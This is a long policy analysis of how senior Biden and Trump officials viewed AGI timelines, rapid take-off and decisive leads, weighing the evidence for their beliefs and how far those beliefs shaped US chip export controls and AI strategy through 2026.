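# What senior US officials believed about AGI timelines under Biden and Trump, and how far it shaped AI policy

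## The officials, their offices, and how a belief about AGI can be known

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do almost any cognitive task a person can do. Several senior officials under President Joe Biden (January 2021 to January 2025) planned for the possibility that it would arrive within years. The White House AI advisers who came in with President Donald Trump in January 2025 called that expectation wrong and harmful. Over the same months, US policy shifted from restricting chip sales and testing the most capable models toward exporting American AI and spreading its use. Because the officials and the policy changed together, it is unclear how much the change in belief affected policy. The new advisers may have changed policy because they thought AGI was far away, or Trump may have wanted a different policy and picked advisers who agreed with it.

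### AGI, timelines and take-off

Officials use the term AGI loosely, and some avoid it. Researchers have no settled definition either, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines it as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human thinking is itself specialised, so a machine that matched it would not be general, and that the word "cognitive" leaves out physical tasks such as walking. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the field, includes one definition that requires only the range and skill of a well-educated adult and another that requires matching the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines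 AGI as outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", but leaves unclear which tasks count and how many are "most".

When someone expects AGI to arrive depends partly on how they define it. Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, has speculated that some models already on sale are a kind of AGI, because Anthropic's model Claude writes code about as well as the company's top engineers. Other commentators deny that anyone will ever reach AGI. Two officials could therefore agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

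An AGI timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive, given as a date or as a probability by a date. The probability is far more informative, since "AGI by 2028" can mean a 15 per cent chance or an 80 per cent one. Governments also prepare for things they think unlikely, as they do for pandemics. A planning assumption is a possibility that officials want their policy to withstand, whether or not they think it probable, so an official who puts the chance of AGI by 2028 at 15 per cent may sign the same memorandum as one who puts it at 80 per cent.

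Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or the military balance on a very large scale, whether or not it meets a definition of AGI. The test in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) covers the mental abilities of a well-educated person and by design leaves out economic effects, so a system could pass it and change little for years if firms were slow to adopt it. Conversely, a narrow system that was extremely good at finding flaws in an enemy's software might upset the military balance and still be useless at ordinary office work.

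Rapid take-off is the idea that an AI system would improve itself quickly and leave all rivals behind. Once AI does the work of AI researchers, each generation helps to build the next. If the first generation takes twelve months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the build times are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of generations fits within 24 months. After 22.5 months the leader has finished four generations, while a rival on the same schedule who started six months late has finished one. If every generation took twelve months, the rival would stay half a generation behind indefinitely. The dispute over take-off is therefore mostly about whether build times would keep shrinking like this. New models need chips, electricity and experiments that take time to run, and if any of these sets a minimum build time, progress becomes steady again.

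### Four separate beliefs

Public argument about AGI tends to mix up four beliefs: when AGI will arrive, how fast progress will go once it is near, how dangerous it will be, and whether one country's lead would be decisive, meaning that rivals could never close or offset it. Someone can easily hold one of these beliefs without the others, as an invented meeting shows. Four officials must advise on whether to license a large sale of AI chips to a rival power.

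Avery expects AGI in three years, followed by steady progress. She expects hazards much like those of any industrial technology, and rivals who catch up within months. She wants government offices to start using AI now and has no strong view on the chips. Brooks expects AGI in thirty years, but he thinks the last stretch will take only weeks. He trusts engineers to keep the systems under control and assumes the designs will leak, so nobody will keep a lead for long. He only wants someone to watch the laboratories for signs of self-improvement.

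Cole thinks AGI is distant, progress is gradual and any lead is temporary. She is still frightened, because an AI system doesn't have to be general to help somebody make a pathogen, and she wants systems tested before release. Dunn also thinks AGI is distant and progress is gradual, but he doesn't share her fears. He votes to refuse the sale because he believes the country with the most computing power will build AI into its armed forces year after year until nobody can catch up.

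Avery has the shortest timeline but no position on the chips, while Dunn takes the hardest line despite expecting to retire before AGI arrives. Restricting chips or lifting a restriction is therefore poor evidence of an official's timeline. Real officials do hold these beliefs in combination, and some of the combinations are reasonable. Believing in rapid take-off makes a decisive lead more plausible, for the reason in the arithmetic above, and a short timeline makes any danger more urgent. But someone can hold one of these beliefs without the others, and refuting one does not refute the rest.

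### Which office decides what

Federal departments hold most of the formal power over AI policy. The Commerce Department matters most, because its Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad. Commerce also houses the body that tests frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Biden's officials set it up as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In July 2025, Trump ordered a programme to promote American AI abroad and gave the choice of export packages to the Commerce Secretary, who had to consult four bodies, including the White House science office (Ballotpedia, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, 2025).

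Two White House staffs compete over AI policy. The National Security Council (NSC) staff, under the national security adviser, coordinates foreign and defence policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises on science. Dean Ball worked at OSTP in 2025 and drafted most of that year's AI strategy, the AI Action Plan. Soon after leaving, he said in a Statecraft interview, *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, that OSTP controls no budget, has no formal power, and in most administrations is "little brother" to the NSC. Former staff told him that Biden's OSTP had about 150 people. It had perhaps 25 or 30 when he left.

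In late May 2025 Marco Rubio, who was running both the State Department and the NSC staff, reorganised the NSC staff. AI work that the NSC staff and OSTP had shared passed to OSTP by default, and much of it to Ball personally. Ball thought the change raised OSTP's standing within the White House but weakened its position in dealing with the departments, because a cabinet secretary can resist one small office more easily than the whole White House.

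Ball also gave the best available account of how someone without money or a legal mandate can have influence. Few people in government had settled ideas about AI, and senior staff needed advice immediately (the chief of staff, he said, looks about ten days ahead). Whoever could say something useful at that moment got invited back. Drafting was another source of influence, because when agencies ask for contradictory changes to a document, the person who "holds the pen" decides what it says. Ball sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, and he estimated that he ran 20 to 40 of these negotiations in parallel. As a result, few people outside the White House could argue with the plan as a whole for most of the process.

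OSTP's influence also had limits. The Action Plan recommended more than 90 steps but could not compel any of them, and it did not settle what the chip rules should contain, because the Bureau of Industry and Security writes those itself. Ball contrasted this with the Biden administration, in which, he had heard, White House staff heavily influenced the chip rules. If he is right, a White House aide's beliefs could shape a chip rule more directly under Biden than under Trump. Ball was describing his own former office and praising his former boss, so his account deserves some skepticism, though he had little reason to invent OSTP's weakness.

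Presidents add individual AI advisers on top of this structure. Trump chose the venture capitalist David Sacks as AI and crypto "czar", a newly created post according to *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024). Sacks was a special government employee, which let him keep his investments, though he had to stand aside from matters that could affect them. That status also limited him to 130 days of service in any 365, about half the working days in a year. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2025) states that any day with pay or more than trivial work counts toward the limit.

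Sacks did have formal duties on AI. Trump's January 2025 order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, made Sacks, the science adviser and the national security adviser jointly responsible for producing the AI Action Plan within 180 days and for reviewing everything agencies had done under Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Beyond such assignments, his influence rested largely on his access to the president.

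Security agencies have since gained influence. In June 2026 Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the former Defense Department) and Homeland Security sixty days to act on the secure deployment of frontier models, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. They had to consult the science adviser, among others.

### The people and their dates

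| Administration | Person | Office | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | Jake Sullivan | National security adviser | January 2021 – January 2025 |
| Biden | Ben Buchanan | NSC director for technology and national security, then White House special adviser for AI | At the White House from 2021; special adviser June 2023 – January 2025 |
| Biden | Gina Raimondo | Secretary of Commerce | March 2021 – January 2025 |
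| Biden | Alan Estevez | Head of the Bureau of Industry and Security | 2022 – January 2025 |
| Trump | Michael Kratsios | Science adviser to the president and director of OSTP | From 2025 |
| Trump | David Sacks | AI and crypto czar | January 2025 – March 2026 |
| Trump | Sriram Krishnan | Senior White House policy adviser for AI | 2025 – June 2026 |
| Trump | Dean Ball | Senior policy adviser, OSTP | April – August 2025 |
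| Trump | Marco Rubio | Secretary of State, also acting national security adviser | Second post from May 2025 |
| Trump | Howard Lutnick | Secretary of Commerce | From February 2025 |
| Trump | Jeffrey Kessler | Head of the Bureau of Industry and Security | From March 2025 |
| Trump | Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence, then also AI czar | August 2026; czar from October 2026 |

Everyone in the Biden rows left by January 2025, and Trump revoked Biden's AI order within days of taking office (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership*, 2025). Because the president and the advisers changed at the same time, the timing cannot show how much each change affected policy. The 2026 departures are more useful because the advisers changed while the president stayed. Sacks's term as czar ended in March (Mitchell, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto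 Czar*, 2026), and Krishnan announced in June that he would leave at the end of that month (Reuters, *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position*, 2026).

Sacks became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was still advising Trump on AI in October, when Clayton succeeded him as czar, according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026). "Czar" is an informal title, and Clayton's influence comes largely from his other jobs. In November he also took temporary charge of the White House cyber office, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026), which cites the news site Axios.

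### Ranking the evidence about belief

No one can directly observe how likely an official privately thought AGI was by 2028. The available evidence, from roughly most to least trustworthy, consists of documents written in office, statements made in office, interviews given after leaving, and reports from unnamed colleagues.

Documents come first because they are dated and were written without knowledge of what happened next. Their weakness is that they record an institution's position, which may differ from what any one official believed. Agencies negotiate the wording, so a sentence about advanced AI may be a compromise among several departments, and a planning assumption can look just like a forecast. The public record is also thin in places, so the absence of the term AGI from a document proves little about what officials believed. Ball said that freedom-of-information law, which makes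 every email a record, affects what federal employees are willing to say, and that officials sometimes classify a discussion to keep other people out of it.

"Superintelligence" used to mean AI that surpasses people in every domain, a stage beyond AGI, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* explains. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" wherever it had written "artificial intelligence". The order covers exactly the technologies in the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, and that definition includes spam filters. The phrase is therefore no evidence that anyone expects AGI when it appears in federal documents written after the order. By November Trump was saying that the Securities and Exchange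 Commission, which regulates financial markets, would make the term mandatory too, as The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reported.

Speeches and interviews given in office also have a date and an identifiable speaker, but they are still public advocacy. Every administration screens appointees for loyalty, and Ball recalled being asked questions that tested whether he could predict the president's position on a subject the two had never discussed. Someone chosen that way will tend to voice the president's view in public, whatever he privately expects. Buchanan's conversation in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), a transcript from a Washington research institute, took place on 9 December, after his side had lost the election and six weeks before he left office. An official in that position has good reason to argue that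 his successors should continue his work.

Officials speak more freely once they have left office, so a later interview is often the richest source on their actual reasoning. But it is prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to remember having expected what in fact happened. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a podcast recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said that many hypotheses he held in 2021, and could not then prove to anyone, "have come true". They may well have, but the ones he singled out concerned the importance of AI and computing power for national security, not when AGI would arrive. Even for those hypotheses, a text from 2021 would be better evidence than his memory of what he thought that year.

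The bias can also affect sceptics' accounts. After a year of rapid progress, an adviser who doubted in 2025 that AGI was near has a motive to recall his doubts in an interview as milder than they were. Former officials also have reputations to protect and new employers to consider.

Accounts from unnamed colleagues are the weakest evidence. They can be reliable about plain facts. For example, an unnamed administration official confirmed that Sacks was leaving, and later events bore this out. They are less reliable about beliefs, because the reader cannot tell whether the source was in the room or had a quarrel with the person described. Second-hand accounts from named sources are only slightly better. Ball's remark about White House staff and the Biden chip rules is one of these, since he presented it as the story "told publicly" that he had also heard privately. Drafts of those rules with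 White House edits on them, or testimony from the Commerce officials who received the edits, would make it stronger evidence.

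## What Biden's senior officials expected from AI

In March 2025 Ben Buchanan told the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein that extraordinarily capable AI systems were likely to arrive during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, though he said he disliked the label AGI. Buchanan had left his post as White House special adviser for AI less than two months earlier, so he spoke as a private citizen with recent inside knowledge.

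Buchanan's forecast changed as other people repeated it. The title of Klein's episode, "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", presented one former adviser's view of what was probable as something the whole government knew. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, a post in his newsletter Understanding AI, that Buchanan thought transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade, which is a later deadline and a different threshold than in the original forecast. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Gary Marcus objected that Klein was far too certain that AGI was imminent, though he agreed that it would matter a great deal when it came. Marcus may be right about the technology, but his objection has no bearing on whether Buchanan sincerely held his view.

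Buchanan's policy advice depended on the forecast less than Klein's title suggests. *'Nvidia has done just fine'* (Combs, 2025) reported that in April 2025 he defended Biden's chip limits on the ground that AI depends on computing power, where the United States and its allies have an enormous advantage. Late that year he told ChinaTalk that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions" to be good policy. He said he would never advise a nation to stake its whole future on superintelligence or to give up first place in AI. His great fear was that America would invent advanced AI and a rival would put it to military use, as Germany worked out how to use the tank after Britain and France invented it.

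### Sullivan's "distinct possibility"

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave his most urgent warning in office three days before leaving, in a phone call to Axios. Its *Behind the Curtain* column reported his view that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China came out ahead. Most of the column is the reporters' paraphrase, including the phrase "God-like powers", and it contains no date for AGI. In direct quotes, Sullivan said he was not an "AI doomer", a dismissive label for people who warn that advanced AI could bring catastrophe, and that government would need a new kind of relationship with private companies that held so much capability.

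Sullivan was more exact after he left office. About a week after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, asked him how "AGI-pilled" he was, meaning how convinced that AGI is close. Sullivan answered that transformative AI within a couple of years was a "distinct possibility" and that he had taken it very seriously as national security adviser. He denied that it was inevitable or certain to come by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very clever people disagreed. Some thought it was coming fast, while others thought that several things had to happen first and might take a long time. He called his view a planning assumption and never gave a probability.

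His views on the other questions about AI were milder than his reputation. He said he had a hard time getting his head round ideas of rapid take-off, such as AI improving itself until a data centre held "a nation of geniuses". He sorted the risks and opportunities into security, economics, society and existential questions, and found the existential ones "too imponderable at the moment". When Labenz pressed him, he said he did take them seriously but felt better equipped to deal with the cyber attacks that AI could assist that year. He did not expect either the United States or China to win outright, and wanted the United States to "compete like hell" while both sides kept enough guardrails to avoid a conflict.

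Labenz objected that Sullivan's plan, to settle concrete problems first as practice for extreme ones, would work only if there was time to practise. Sullivan replied that he would give the same advice even if he assumed a very fast scenario. He had read *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems begin to improve themselves within about two years, and had called people to ask how accurate it was. Some technologists found it entirely credible and others less so. Sullivan's reply is reasonable, since a government with no rules for testing models would be worse placed in any emergency. But he did not explain how Congress, which by his own account acts only after real-world harm, would learn quickly enough. He has since considered a wider range of outcomes in an article with Tal Feldman that sets out eight scenarios for competition with China, as PBS noted in February 2026.

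### Scaling laws and the bet on computing power

Sullivan's staff had stronger convictions than he did, and had formed them before entering government. Buchanan dates his to 2018–2020, when researchers worked out scaling laws, which describe how language models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. He gives most credit to a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and the team that later founded Anthropic.

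The relationship is simple to write down. Researchers measure how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, and this error falls as a power of the computation used in training:

error ∝ C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computation and α is a small positive number. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computation multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the error falls by 11 per cent. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by another 11 per cent. Progress is dependable, but each step takes ten times as much computation as the one before. A country that cannot get enough chips for the next step has to wait or find a method that needs less computation.

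This is a good argument that chips matter, but a much weaker one for any particular AGI date. Predicting a date requires assuming that the pattern will continue far beyond the range researchers have measured and that companies will keep paying for it. It also requires deciding what level of error in predicting words would amount to human ability across all cognitive tasks, which the formula doesn't specify. Buchanan pointed to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in May 2020, as further evidence that big investments brought real gains in what machines could do. That summer he published an essay in Foreign Affairs arguing that American policy should worry less about data and more about computing power. Because the essay, unlike his later recollections, dates from before he took office, it is good evidence that he already believed chips were important. It does not show what he believed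 about AGI timelines that year.

Chris McGuire, who spent almost three years on Biden's NSC staff and became its deputy senior director for technology, described the staff's thinking in a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He said that in 2021 and 2022 they had a "theory" that the scaling laws would hold, so AI that looked mediocre would become extremely good quite soon, and whoever had the most computing power would benefit most. He imagined AI handling military logistics, advising commanders and shifting the balance in cyber operations. He thought a model that could think as well as people even at niche tasks would be extraordinarily valuable, and one that could do so at every task would be more valuable still. Some colleagues were completely certain of the theory, but McGuire thought he was among those who considered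 it a strong possibility and not guaranteed.

Officials who disagreed about AGI timelines could still agree on policy, because they judged that restricting chip sales to China would pay off whether or not very powerful AI arrived soon. If they were right, the probability of fast progress doesn't affect the decision. It does matter if the restrictions would do net harm in a world of slow progress, for instance by reducing American firms' sales and pushing China to make its own chips. If that loss is L, the gain in a world of fast progress is G, and the probability of fast progress is p, the restrictions are worth having when p is greater than L/(G + L). If the gain is nine times the loss, any probability above 10 per cent is enough, so an official who thought AGI a long shot and a colleague who thought it nearly certain could both support the controls. The real dispute is over the size of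 L, which officials could misjudge whatever their timelines.

### How the idea entered the White House

The staff who held this theory mostly knew one another already. The Wire China (2025), which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials from the Biden and both Trump administrations, traced much of the policy to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Jason Matheny led. Its scholars included Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, who wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten control over chips and the machines that make them. McGuire was then leading research at a commission Congress had set up to study AI and national security, which also recommended export controls on China in 2021.

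All five had joined the administration by 2021. Matheny headed the national security division of the White House science office until 2022. Chhabra became the NSC's coordinator for technology and national security, and Khan worked there as a director. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the chip controls because he got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. One former Commerce official recalled that Chhabra knew exactly what he was doing from his first day.

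Sullivan said in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that he created the NSC's technology directorate from nothing, and that he had staff who would bang on his door to remind him of chip controls when a war or crisis was taking up his day. Buchanan similarly recalls that few people cared about AI while the White House was dealing with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine, and that Sullivan gave the group "a lot of rope". The controls came out in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the staff acted before public excitement about AI could have influenced them. This makes it easier to believe that their theory was sincere.

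It also means that a small group with one shared background supplied much of the expertise. Sullivan seems to have known the danger of hearing from only one side. He told Labenz that he met the leaders of all the leading AI laboratories, and also investors, academics and technologists who were sceptical about AI. He hardly used the tools himself in those years, but demonstrations of models, starting early in his time as national security adviser, impressed him in a way that descriptions had not. A demonstration shows only what a model can do now, so a laboratory chief who predicts rapid progress has a good deal of influence over the audience's guess about how fast models will improve. The chiefs know more than anyone about unreleased models, but they also have a commercial interest in being taken seriously. No public record shows what they told him about dates, if they mentioned any.

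In 2022 Sullivan also assembled officials from several agencies in the White House Situation Room for a planning exercise about an AI arms race between the United States and China. According to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, the scenarios ranged from trade wars to real wars and "possibly even the arrival of AGI". The details and results are classified. The reference to AGI is the reporter's, and Sullivan did not discuss that part in his January 2026 interview for the article.

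The exercise suggests that somebody in the White House thought AGI worth senior officials' time in 2022, which was unusual for a government. But planners rehearse events that they consider unlikely, so an exercise covering everything from tariffs to war doesn't show that they expected any of them. It probably didn't prompt the chip controls. The Wire China reported that Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, and Sullivan said that the scenarios assumed they would stay in place. "Maybe that was a failure of imagination on my part," he said, admitting that the planners never considered that a later American government might roll back its own restrictions.

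### Disagreement inside the administration

Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, was the most senior official to voice doubts in public. In December 2024, with about six weeks left in her post, she said that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand". In 2023 officials had spent months debating how powerful a chip American firms could still sell to China. Her department proposed letting Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, sell something "basically equivalent" to a chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the 2022 limits. One person familiar with the debate told The Wire China that the White House and the three other agencies involved all rejected the idea.

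Raimondo nevertheless supported extending the restrictions to Chinese companies' facilities abroad, and one person familiar with her negotiations with allied governments recalled that she was very willing to threaten them. Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce bureau that writes export controls, had defended acting alone in October 2022, before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to join, as a "down payment" that showed American commitment. Thea Kendler, one of his senior officials, later said the hard part was deciding what to restrict and what to sell, because the information kept changing. The dispute was over thresholds and costs, and none of the three officials is on record as saying that AGI was far away. An official could believe it was close and still think that chip limits would merely delay China at great expense.

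In July 2024 Arati Prabhakar, who had directed the science office since 2022, called AI a "today problem", according to The Verge's *Biden’s top tech adviser says AI is a ‘today problem’* (2024), and argued that it was time to regulate it. The president's science adviser was thus publicly arguing for AI policy on grounds that didn't depend on AGI. Her remark doesn't show when she expected AGI, since an official can want rules for existing systems whatever she expects of future ones.

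Former officials recall Biden telling his staff to use a "scalpel" on chip controls and keep them narrow. Four people told The Wire China that he said to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China more generally. Neither instruction refers to how quickly AI would improve. Members of his senior team told Axios privately that every decision on AI came back to keeping China from getting ahead. They spoke anonymously, but they had no obvious reason to cite China if a belief in AGI was driving their decisions.

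### The reasons that officials gave in public

Senior officials' public case for their policies mostly rested on things other than AGI arriving within a few years, which they might be expected to mention if they believed it. In September 2022 Sullivan said in a speech that staying "a couple of generations ahead" of China in technologies such as chips was no longer enough and that America "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The speech set no deadline. Chhabra later defended it with a comparison to the Cold War, when Western governments jointly limited exports to the Soviet bloc without aiming to keep the Soviets a fixed two generations behind. He argued that the idea of a fixed lead became popular only after the Soviet Union collapsed and the West no longer faced a major enemy. His argument depends on China's hostility and would stand even if AI progress were slow.

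The administration justified the October 2022 controls by pointing to the use of advanced chips in nuclear weapons work and code-breaking. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that everything in that justification was "completely true" and that it was enough by itself. But Chhabra said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that views on where language models were heading had been "a big focus" at the time, and that nuclear modelling was the easiest thing for people to understand. He conceded that weapons work did not use enough chips for the controls to really affect it. Chris Miller, who wrote the history *Chip War*, agrees with Chhabra. Brookings, a Washington think tank, quotes Miller as saying that the "real cause" of the controls was the NSC's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI.

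Chhabra's account is the more convincing of the two, partly because it is less flattering to him. By his account, officials gave the public a true reason that was not their main one. The main reason was still a belief about computing power, and McGuire's description of his colleagues shows that they differed widely over how far more computing power would take AI.

The October 2024 national security memorandum on AI dealt largely with putting existing models to use. Sullivan summarised its message as America leading at the frontier but having fallen behind in applying AI to national security. Buchanan recalled a line in its introduction about a paradigm shift within AI, aimed at defence and intelligence officials who felt they had been doing AI since the 1980s. Both men helped produce the memorandum, and neither mentioned a date for AGI when describing it.

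In the administration's last weeks, talk about AGI became more explicit, at least in private. In January 2025 Biden's officials issued the diffusion rule, which limited AI chip exports by country. TIME reported that some US officials believed the first superpower to reach AGI would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage in weapons, science and the economy, but it did not name them or say whether they worked in the White House. TIME also described two shocks over the Christmas holidays: OpenAI's o3 model scored 88 per cent on reasoning tests where no earlier system had passed 5 per cent, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model better than any openly available American one. The rule was more than 200 pages long, so it is very unlikely that officials wrote it in response to those events. According to The Wire China, they were worried that China was buying chips through other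 countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

### Whether they "expected AGI within years"

Buchanan can fairly be said to have expected AGI, if "expected" means "thought likely" and the extraordinarily capable systems he described count as AGI. The same is roughly true of Chhabra. In September 2025 he said that transformative capabilities would probably appear within three years. He spoke of a "60% or 70%" chance but added that everyone should discount such estimates. By then he was head of national security policy at Anthropic, which sells the technology and lobbies for chip controls, and he used "we" when giving the company's view. He may have joined because he already believed this, and the job may have strengthened the belief, but an outsider can't separate the two effects.

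Sullivan thought AGI might come within years and that a responsible government had to be ready for it. This was more a claim about policy than a forecast. McGuire's "strong possibility" referred to the scaling laws, so it was not an AGI forecast either. There is no good evidence on whether Raimondo, Estevez, Prabhakar or Biden expected AGI soon. People who describe what "the Biden administration" expected are usually attributing the opinions of a few NSC staff members to all of these officials.

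The case is weaker still because every forecast that gives a date comes from after January 2025. Buchanan gave his less than three months after the o3 results, when many people in Washington and Silicon Valley were bringing their predictions forward, as the policy analyst Gregory Allen told TIME. He may have reached his conclusion only that winter. The evidence from earlier years is solid on a narrower point. Before 2021 the future officials had argued in print that computing power would decide the AI competition, and in 2022 they restricted chips on that basis, when most of the world was paying little attention.

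Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, came closest to asking directly about the missing years when he asked Chhabra how much a "single-digit, low double-digit probability" of science-fiction outcomes had figured in policymaking. Chhabra replied by describing how much of Anthropic's programming its own model now did, and how cheaply an attacker could use AI to repeat a famous data breach. He did not say what probability he or anyone else had used in the White House.

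## What Trump's AI advisers said about AGI in 2025

Trump's AI advisers gave no probabilities for AGI either, but they said publicly, while in office, that other people's predictions had already failed. David Sacks did so in a post on X on 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. Axios covered the post in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, and the blog New Savanna reprinted it in *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025).

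"The Doomer narratives were wrong," Sacks began. He said the doomers had expected a rapid take-off to a godlike superintelligence. He thought the opposite was happening and gave several reasons, which bear on different questions.

| Sacks's claim | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|
| The leading models score about the same on tests | Whether one company has a large lead |
| Companies keep overtaking one another | Whether a rapid take-off has begun |
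| Models are specialising, for instance in coding or mathematics | Whether a single model will do everything |
| Openly available models offer 80–90 per cent of the capability at 10–20 per cent of the cost | Whether a few companies will control AI |
| People must still set the goals, prompt the models and check the output | How close AI is to AGI |
| Predictions of mass job loss are "as overhyped as AGI itself" | How close AI is to AGI, and what it will do to work |

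Only the last two claims concern when AGI will arrive, and neither includes a date. Someone could call AGI overhyped because they think enthusiasts expect it in 2027, and still expect it in 2032. Sacks also hedged, writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that the market might still shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended.

Sacks thought the most likely dystopia was a combination of corporate and state power, in which technology companies' content moderation teams become a tool of government censorship. Several strong competitors make that harder, so he welcomed the news that no company was pulling far ahead. He quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power among many combinations of people and AI. Of the four beliefs set out earlier, Sacks was addressing take-off and decisive leads, and said very little about timelines.

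### Why overtaking does not rule out take-off

Sacks's description of the market was accurate that week, and some of the evidence came from people who disagreed with his conclusion. *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer published the day after the launch, judged that GPT-5 was not much better than anything already on sale and performed about as well as o3, OpenAI's own earlier model. Marcus's *GPT-5 hot take* called it "still part of the pack" and noted that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, beat it on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Sacks counted five major American companies in the race without naming them, while *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) listed eight.

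Similar test scores can hide real differences, though. A model that scores 98 per cent on a test makes half as many mistakes as one that scores 96. Scores also bunch together as models approach the maximum, even if one model is improving much faster at things the test doesn't measure.

Sacks's claim about overtaking is the strongest of the set because he supported it with an argument that companies could not keep leapfrogging one another if any of them had achieved a rapid take-off. He is right about that, and it follows that no company had achieved one by August 2025. His argument fails when he concludes from this that none will.

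The earlier example, in which build times keep halving and the rival starts six months late, shows why. For the first 18 months, an outsider would see the same thing as if every generation took a year: one company releases a model and the other is about to. At month 20 the leader is one generation ahead, which looks like an ordinary lead, but by month 23 it is three ahead. From evidence that the companies were close at month 15, the outsider could infer almost nothing about whether build times were halving or constant.

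The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz used a historical example to make the same point in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025). Someone who heard in 1906 that the risk of a great-power war was growing would have been foolish to call the warning false in 1911 because no war had come. *AI 2027*, the scenario that Sullivan read, had put the start of self-improvement about two years ahead, so it was not yet due in August 2025. Sacks may have had less careful predictions in mind, but he named none, and a forecast is hard to refute without saying when it was supposed to come true.

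His observation still deserves some weight. Some people had expected the leading company's advantage to widen steadily as it earned more money and attracted better staff, and this had not happened. Close competition also suggests that companies copy each other quickly. If a take-off began, the outcome would depend on whether rivals could copy a new generation faster than the leader could build the next, and the competition so far is modest evidence that they could.

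Specialisation is weaker evidence, because much of the variety on sale reflects what customers will pay for and how long they will wait. In *GPT-5*, Zvi counted at least three models that OpenAI had released under that name: a fast one, a slower one that reasons for longer, and an even more expensive one. This variety is a reason to doubt that one product will capture the whole market, which was part of Sacks's point, but has little bearing on how capable the best system is.

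The claim about open models, which anyone can download and run, is about value for money. By Sacks's own figures, they provide four to nine times as much capability per dollar as closed models, which is an excellent bargain for routine work. But a customer whose task requires the missing 10 or 20 per cent of capability can't get it done by buying more of the cheaper model, and research on AI itself is probably a task of that kind.

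### Prompting, checking and the length of tasks

Sacks's best evidence about AGI itself was that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. People had to supply context, write careful prompts, check the results and repeat the process. Srinivasan described this as AI working "middle-to-middle", whereas a human worker can do a job from start to finish.

The part about objectives is irrelevant, because a system that waited for instructions could still be AGI. Most employees don't choose their firm's objectives either. The need for prompting and checking matters much more, because a system that needs constant supervision is not doing the whole task.

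METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures something close to this. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person a known amount of time, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length had been growing exponentially for years. According to Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, GPT-5 fitted the existing curve perfectly, the same week many people were calling it proof of a slowdown. Exponential growth is easy to underrate, since a length that doubles every six months goes from one hour to 16 hours in two years.

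The same issue of the newsletter reported a METR finding that supports Sacks's view that people must check AI output. AI agents, models that carry out a series of steps by themselves, often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood because the tests, formatting or general quality were poor. METR warned that automatically scored tests may therefore overestimate how useful agents are in practice. The task-length measure also requires only a 50% success rate, so someone has to check which attempts succeeded. Task lengths could grow quickly without removing the need for these checks.

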